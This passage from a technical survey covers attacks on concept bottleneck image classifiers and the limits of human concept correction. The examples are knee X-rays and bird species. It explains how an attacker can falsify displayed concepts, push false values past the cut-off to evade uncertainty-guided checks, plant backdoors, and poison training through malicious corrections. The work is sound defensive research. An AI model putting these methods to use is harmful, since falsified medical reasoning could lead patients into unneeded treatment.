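None of the four studies showed users a concept display that an attacker had manipulated. Sinha and colleagues falsified displays but did not show them to users. The three experts in the CAT trial did no better than chance, but they were sorting training records, not using a model. Bogani and colleagues did not systematically vary even the number of accidental errors, which they list as a limitation.

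Accidental errors are a poor substitute for deliberate manipulation because they aren't chosen to support the model's answer. In the sparrow experiment, accidental errors could produce a list with some concepts pointing to each species, which would be a sign that something was wrong. But if the model called a Le Conte's sparrow a Savannah sparrow, an attacker could make the display show all three Savannah features and none of the Le Conte's ones. Participants knew which species each feature pointed to, but a user who checked this list against the answer would find no conflict and would have to check it against the photograph to discover the problem.

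Falsifying so many entries gives people more chances to notice. If the active users, who corrected about half of the wrong bird entries, judged each one independently, only about one in 64 would leave six false entries untouched. A single false entry would go uncorrected half the time among these users and two thirds of the time among all users. An attacker who needs only one false reason, like the bone spur that leads to an unnecessary operation, would therefore do best to change only that entry. These figures assume that people would correct planted errors as often as accidental ones, which is probably optimistic because an attacker can pick whichever concept is hardest to judge.

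Bogani and colleagues' design could test this with few changes. One group would see correct concept lists, one would see lists with the model's own errors, and one would see lists with the same number of errors chosen by an attacker. All three groups would see the same answers. Counting corrections would show how often people catch each kind of error. In a knee study, the participants should be radiologists, and they should also choose a treatment, because in this attack the grade can be right while the treatment is wrong.

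## Can checking and correcting concepts undo the manipulation?

Correcting concepts can undo some manipulation, but a partial correction can turn a right answer wrong, and even full correction doesn't repair a class predictor that learned from bad labels. When Park and colleagues trained a bird model on clean labels and then corrected all its concepts, it identified 99.8% of the birds correctly. When they flipped 40% of the concept labels before training, it identified only 53.1% after the same correction.

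### The early results

In 2020, Koh and colleagues measured how much corrections help. On the knee data, they replaced the model's concept values with the radiologists' recorded ones, one concept after another, and recomputed the severity grade each time. They chose the order beforehand on separate data and used it for every knee. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

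The independent model did slightly worse than the sequential and joint models with no corrections, but better than both with all ten corrections. Corrections supply true concept values, and only the independent model's class predictor was trained on those.

Corrections also helped on birds, though it took several to make a large difference. Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, in random order, so one question about wing colour settled every wing colour entry. The sequential and joint models passed on logits, which have no natural value for "yes" or "no", so the researchers used the 95th percentile of the training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

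Koh and colleagues found that correcting the concepts made one knee model slightly worse. They had trained it jointly with a very low weight on the concept loss, so its concept values did not match their names well. They also called their bird results optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

### One correction can be worse than none

In the toy knee model, the answer is "severe" when 2a + 2b + 3c exceeds 2.5. The knee has spurs on the femur and tibia and a normal joint space, so its true values for (a, b, c) are (1, 1, 0). The attack that falsifies the display changed the predicted values to (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), displayed as "no, no, yes", without changing the answer from "severe". The table shows what happens as a radiologist corrects the entries.

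| Entries corrected | Values | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 3.1 | Severe |
| Femur spur | (1, 0.1, 0.9) | 4.9 | Severe |
| Both spurs | (1, 1, 0.9) | 6.7 | Severe |
| Joint space | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.4 | Not severe |
| Joint space and femur spur | (1, 0.1, 0) | 2.2 | Not severe |
| All three | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | Severe |

The answer is wrong whenever she has corrected the joint space but not both spurs. She would probably start with the joint space, since it is the only sign marked as present. She sees on the X-ray that the space is normal and sets the value to 0, and the answer changes to "not severe". Her correction has made a correct diagnosis wrong, although it looks as if she has caught a false reason and fixed a false diagnosis.

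Confirming an entry can matter as much as changing it. The attack that changes the answer but not the display lowered the concept values to (0.67, 0.57, 0) and the score to 2.48, which changed the answer to "not severe". The display still correctly shows "yes, yes, no", so the radiologist finds nothing to change. If the software sets a value to exactly 1 or 0 when she confirms it, the score returns to 4 and the answer is right again. If the software records only changes, the answer stays wrong.

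Corrections can also do harm when there is no attacker. In an ImageNet test reported in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the value of every concept known to be present in the picture increased accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. Out of 10,000 pictures, this corrected about 750 wrong answers but made about 220 right ones wrong. In *SL-CBM* (2026), replacing predicted bird concepts with the true ones improved the paper's own design, which ties concepts to the right part of the picture, but made a post-hoc CBM and one other design worse. The paper attributes the harm to concepts that those models had not learned faithfully.

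Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even careful corrections can make a model less accurate. They took bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly and followed the common practice of entering "no" for any feature that isn't visible. The error rose to more than seven times its original level, because a feature can be present but hidden, such as a black wing behind a branch. In the toy model, a radiologist who enters "no" for the tibia spur because the X-ray cuts off the tibia lowers the score from 4 to 2, so the model no longer classifies the severe knee as severe.

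The other problem comes from the majority vote on the bird labels. Most black terns in the data have black underparts, so the vote labels them all that way, but a few have white underparts. If someone truthfully corrects the label for one of those birds to white, the model can name the wrong species.

### The burden of 112 entries

The number of corrections needed depends heavily on their order. To halve the error in predicting species, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 of the 112 bird concepts in random order but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predictions were least certain. When they corrected whole groups of related concepts, they needed 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 when they started with the least certain.

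They estimated that a person needs about 0.7 seconds per concept, based on the time crowdworkers took to label the birds. At that rate, 12 concepts take about 8 seconds, 43 take 30 seconds and all 112 take 78 seconds. Checking every entry for the 5,794 test photographs would take 126 hours, or more than three working weeks. At the slower pace that Ramaswamy and colleagues measured for long lists, the check would take twice as long.

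The user can also make a mistake on each entry they check. Someone who is right 95% of the time would get five or six of the 112 entries wrong. The bird models of Koh and colleagues got only three or four wrong, so this person would make an unmanipulated display less accurate by checking all of it. The same check would help a lot after a confounding attack, which leaves about 25 false entries in a typical bird display.

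*Measuring What Matters* has a simple formula for whether a CBM is worth the trouble in routine work:

work saved = share of cases the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

If a person checks every concept in every case, the second term is 1 and the model saves no work. Checking 12 of 112 concepts reduces the term to 0.11, so the model could save up to 89% of the work. The benchmark's scheme triggers a request for help only when the model's probability for its answer falls in an uncertain middle range, so an attack that falsifies the displayed concepts while keeping the answer confident would never trigger one.

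The ten knee concepts are different because a radiologist can check them all on every X-ray. But radiologists grade knees from these same signs, so a radiologist who checks them all has already done most of the grading. The model then only combines her findings into a grade.

### Checking the least confident concepts first

Uncertainty-guided correction starts with the concept values closest to 0.5, on the assumption that a model is usually least sure of the concepts it gets wrong. Park and colleagues tested it on models trained with flipped concept labels. The table gives the share of birds that the model named correctly.

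| Labels flipped in training | No correction | Ten random concepts | Ten least confident concepts | All 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 53.1% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, ten well-chosen corrections more than made up for the accuracy lost to the noise. Park and colleagues reached a slightly higher accuracy, 85.1%, by combining the corrections with sharpness-aware training. They used the model's uncertainty to estimate which concepts the noise had damaged most, because they could identify those exactly only by comparing the model with one trained on clean labels. They assume that this uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

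An attacker can break that assumption by pushing a false concept well past the cut-off. If an attack moves a bone spur from 0.9 to 0.02, the false "no" goes to the bottom of the list of entries to check, below every value that is actually uncertain. In the falsified toy knee, all three values are 0.4 away from the cut-off, so uncertainty doesn't show which to check first. A milder attack, (0.4, 0.4, 0.7), would fail against this method because the radiologist would check the two spurs first, and the answer would stay "severe" at every step. Pushing false values further past the cut-off probably requires larger changes to the image, but neither Shin and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested the method on attacked images, so how much protection this gives is unknown.

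Confident mistakes also happen by accident. When Penaloza and colleagues covered up a bird's white underparts, an ordinary CBM confidently predicted that the bird didn't have them. Shin and colleagues found that the method lost its advantage over other correction orders on extremely noisy inputs. They suspect that when a concept predictor is very inaccurate, its confidence has little to do with whether it is right.

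The other practical ways of choosing an order have the same weakness, because they also depend on the values that the attacker has altered. One multiplies each concept's value by its weight and starts with the concepts that contribute most to the answer. For the falsified knee, the contributions are 0.2, 0.2 and 2.7, so the radiologist would begin with the joint space and spoil the answer. Another estimates how much each possible correction would change the answer, and weights the possibilities by the model's own probabilities.

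Checking concepts in random order is useful for detecting an attack, though it is poor at repairing one. Suppose a user checks 12 of the 112 bird entries at random. If 25 of the 112 are false, the user has a 96% chance of finding at least one and will find 2.7 on average. If the list has not been manipulated and 3% of its entries are wrong, the user will find 0.4 on average, so several false entries in a small sample are a reason to distrust the whole list. If only one entry is false, the chance of finding it is 11%.

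### When the fault lies beyond the concepts

Correction replaces the concept predictor's output but leaves the class predictor unchanged, so full correction stops working on models trained with many wrong labels. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, the fully corrected bird models reached 98.4%, 95.7% and 89.4% accuracy, so most of their errors came from the concept predictor. With 40% flipped, the fully corrected model was well below the 74.3% that the clean model reached without correction.

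Park and colleagues tracked the class predictor's weights on the concepts that mattered most for recognising a Le Conte's sparrow. At 20% noise, the concepts' order of importance was largely intact. At 40%, concepts that have little to do with the species had gained influence, and "grey back" had almost no weight, so a user who corrected it would barely affect the model's prediction.

The training method can preserve some of the value of corrections. Penaloza and colleagues found that noise made corrections much less effective in CBMs trained with the usual concept loss. With their preference-based loss, corrections still worked well, and their effect dropped severely only at the highest noise levels, such as 40%.

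A backdoor in the class predictor still works even when every concept is correct. In the earlier example, the tampered model classified a knee with all three signs as "not severe" because the image also showed a metal screw and a film marker. All five concepts really are present, so the radiologist has nothing to correct.

Some models also use the input to compute the rule that links concepts to the answer, so disturbing the input disturbs the rule. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested several designs on noisy inputs. LICEM, whose rule can vary freely from one input to the next, made large errors and recovered poorly even when every concept was corrected. Suppose an altered X-ray changed the toy model's weights from 2, 2 and 3 to 0.5 each. The true concepts (1, 1, 0) would then score 1 instead of 4, though the user would still see every concept displayed correctly. The proposed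 remedy is to let the model choose only from a small, fixed set of rules, which limits how much of the input can bypass the concepts.

### Corrections as a way in

Anyone who can correct a concept can also falsify it, without knowing the model's internals or carefully altering an image. For example, a dishonest user can hide severe knee arthritis by setting one bone spur concept to "no".

Research has mostly measured the effect of mistaken corrections. Park and colleagues deliberately entered wrong values for randomly chosen concepts. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few such errors, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more. A malicious user could do more damage by choosing the concepts with the most influence on the answer.

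Making a model more responsive to true corrections also makes it more vulnerable to false ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares its own design with a concept embedding model, where information can bypass the concepts more easily. Its design, which relies more on its concepts, gained more from right corrections and lost more when all the corrections were wrong. If a model ignored its concepts, neither malicious nor honest users could change its answers by editing them. Restricting who can make corrections, and recording the original values and answer beside the changed ones, would address the problem without making corrections less effective.

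A false correction does more damage if the system learns from it. Penaloza and colleagues point out that every correction produces a new concept label, which developers can use for further training. They trained a model on a quarter of the bird data, then updated it using only concept labels for the rest. One version got worse when it received more labels, probably because it drifted too far from the original model. Tying each update to the previous version fixed this. They assumed the new labels were honest. If they weren't, users could poison the training data without having access to it.

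Sinha and Zhang describe a design that stores past corrections in a memory to help with later cases. A single false correction from an attacker could therefore affect images the attacker never saw.

### Repairing the model after discovery

Once someone has identified the bad labels, the surest repair is to correct them and train the model again. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes a faster method that estimates the retrained model from the existing one. It starts from a list of the wrong concept labels and their corrected values, and calculates how much the correction would shift the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training:

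new parameters ≈ old parameters − H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss after correcting the labels)

The slope gives the direction in which the old parameters no longer fit the data. H measures how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move, so dividing the slope by H gives the step length.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which estimates the fraction of ten similar knees that have a spur. Six are labeled "yes" and four "no", so the model has learned 0.6. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its second derivative H is 10. An audit finds that two of the "no" labels should be "yes". With the corrected labels, the slope of the loss at 0.6 is 10 × 0.6 − 8 = −2. Subtracting the slope divided by H gives a new estimate of 0.6 + 2/10 = 0.8, the same value as retraining. In a neural network, one such step only approximates retraining, and the approximation tends to get worse as the required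 change grows.

*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method that edits the concept predictor first and then the class predictor, because a class predictor trained on the old concept values has learned from their errors too. Unlike correcting concepts one image at a time, this can change the weights that made the wrong answers possible. The paper also covers removing bad training examples and adding new ones, and analyses how far the edited model can be from a retrained one.

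Neither method finds the bad labels, which is the difficult part. A user who reports one false bone spur has found a wrong prediction, which could come from an altered image, a wrong label or an ordinary mistake. If an attacker altered the image, there are no bad labels to remove. If an audit uncovers a backdoor, for example by spotting a species with five times as many photographs as the others, the auditor has a list of suspicious records to delete. Deleting 2% of the data is also a smaller edit than undoing wrong labels throughout the dataset. The auditor can then test the repair by writing the trigger into the concept values and checking whether the model still gives the attacker's answer.
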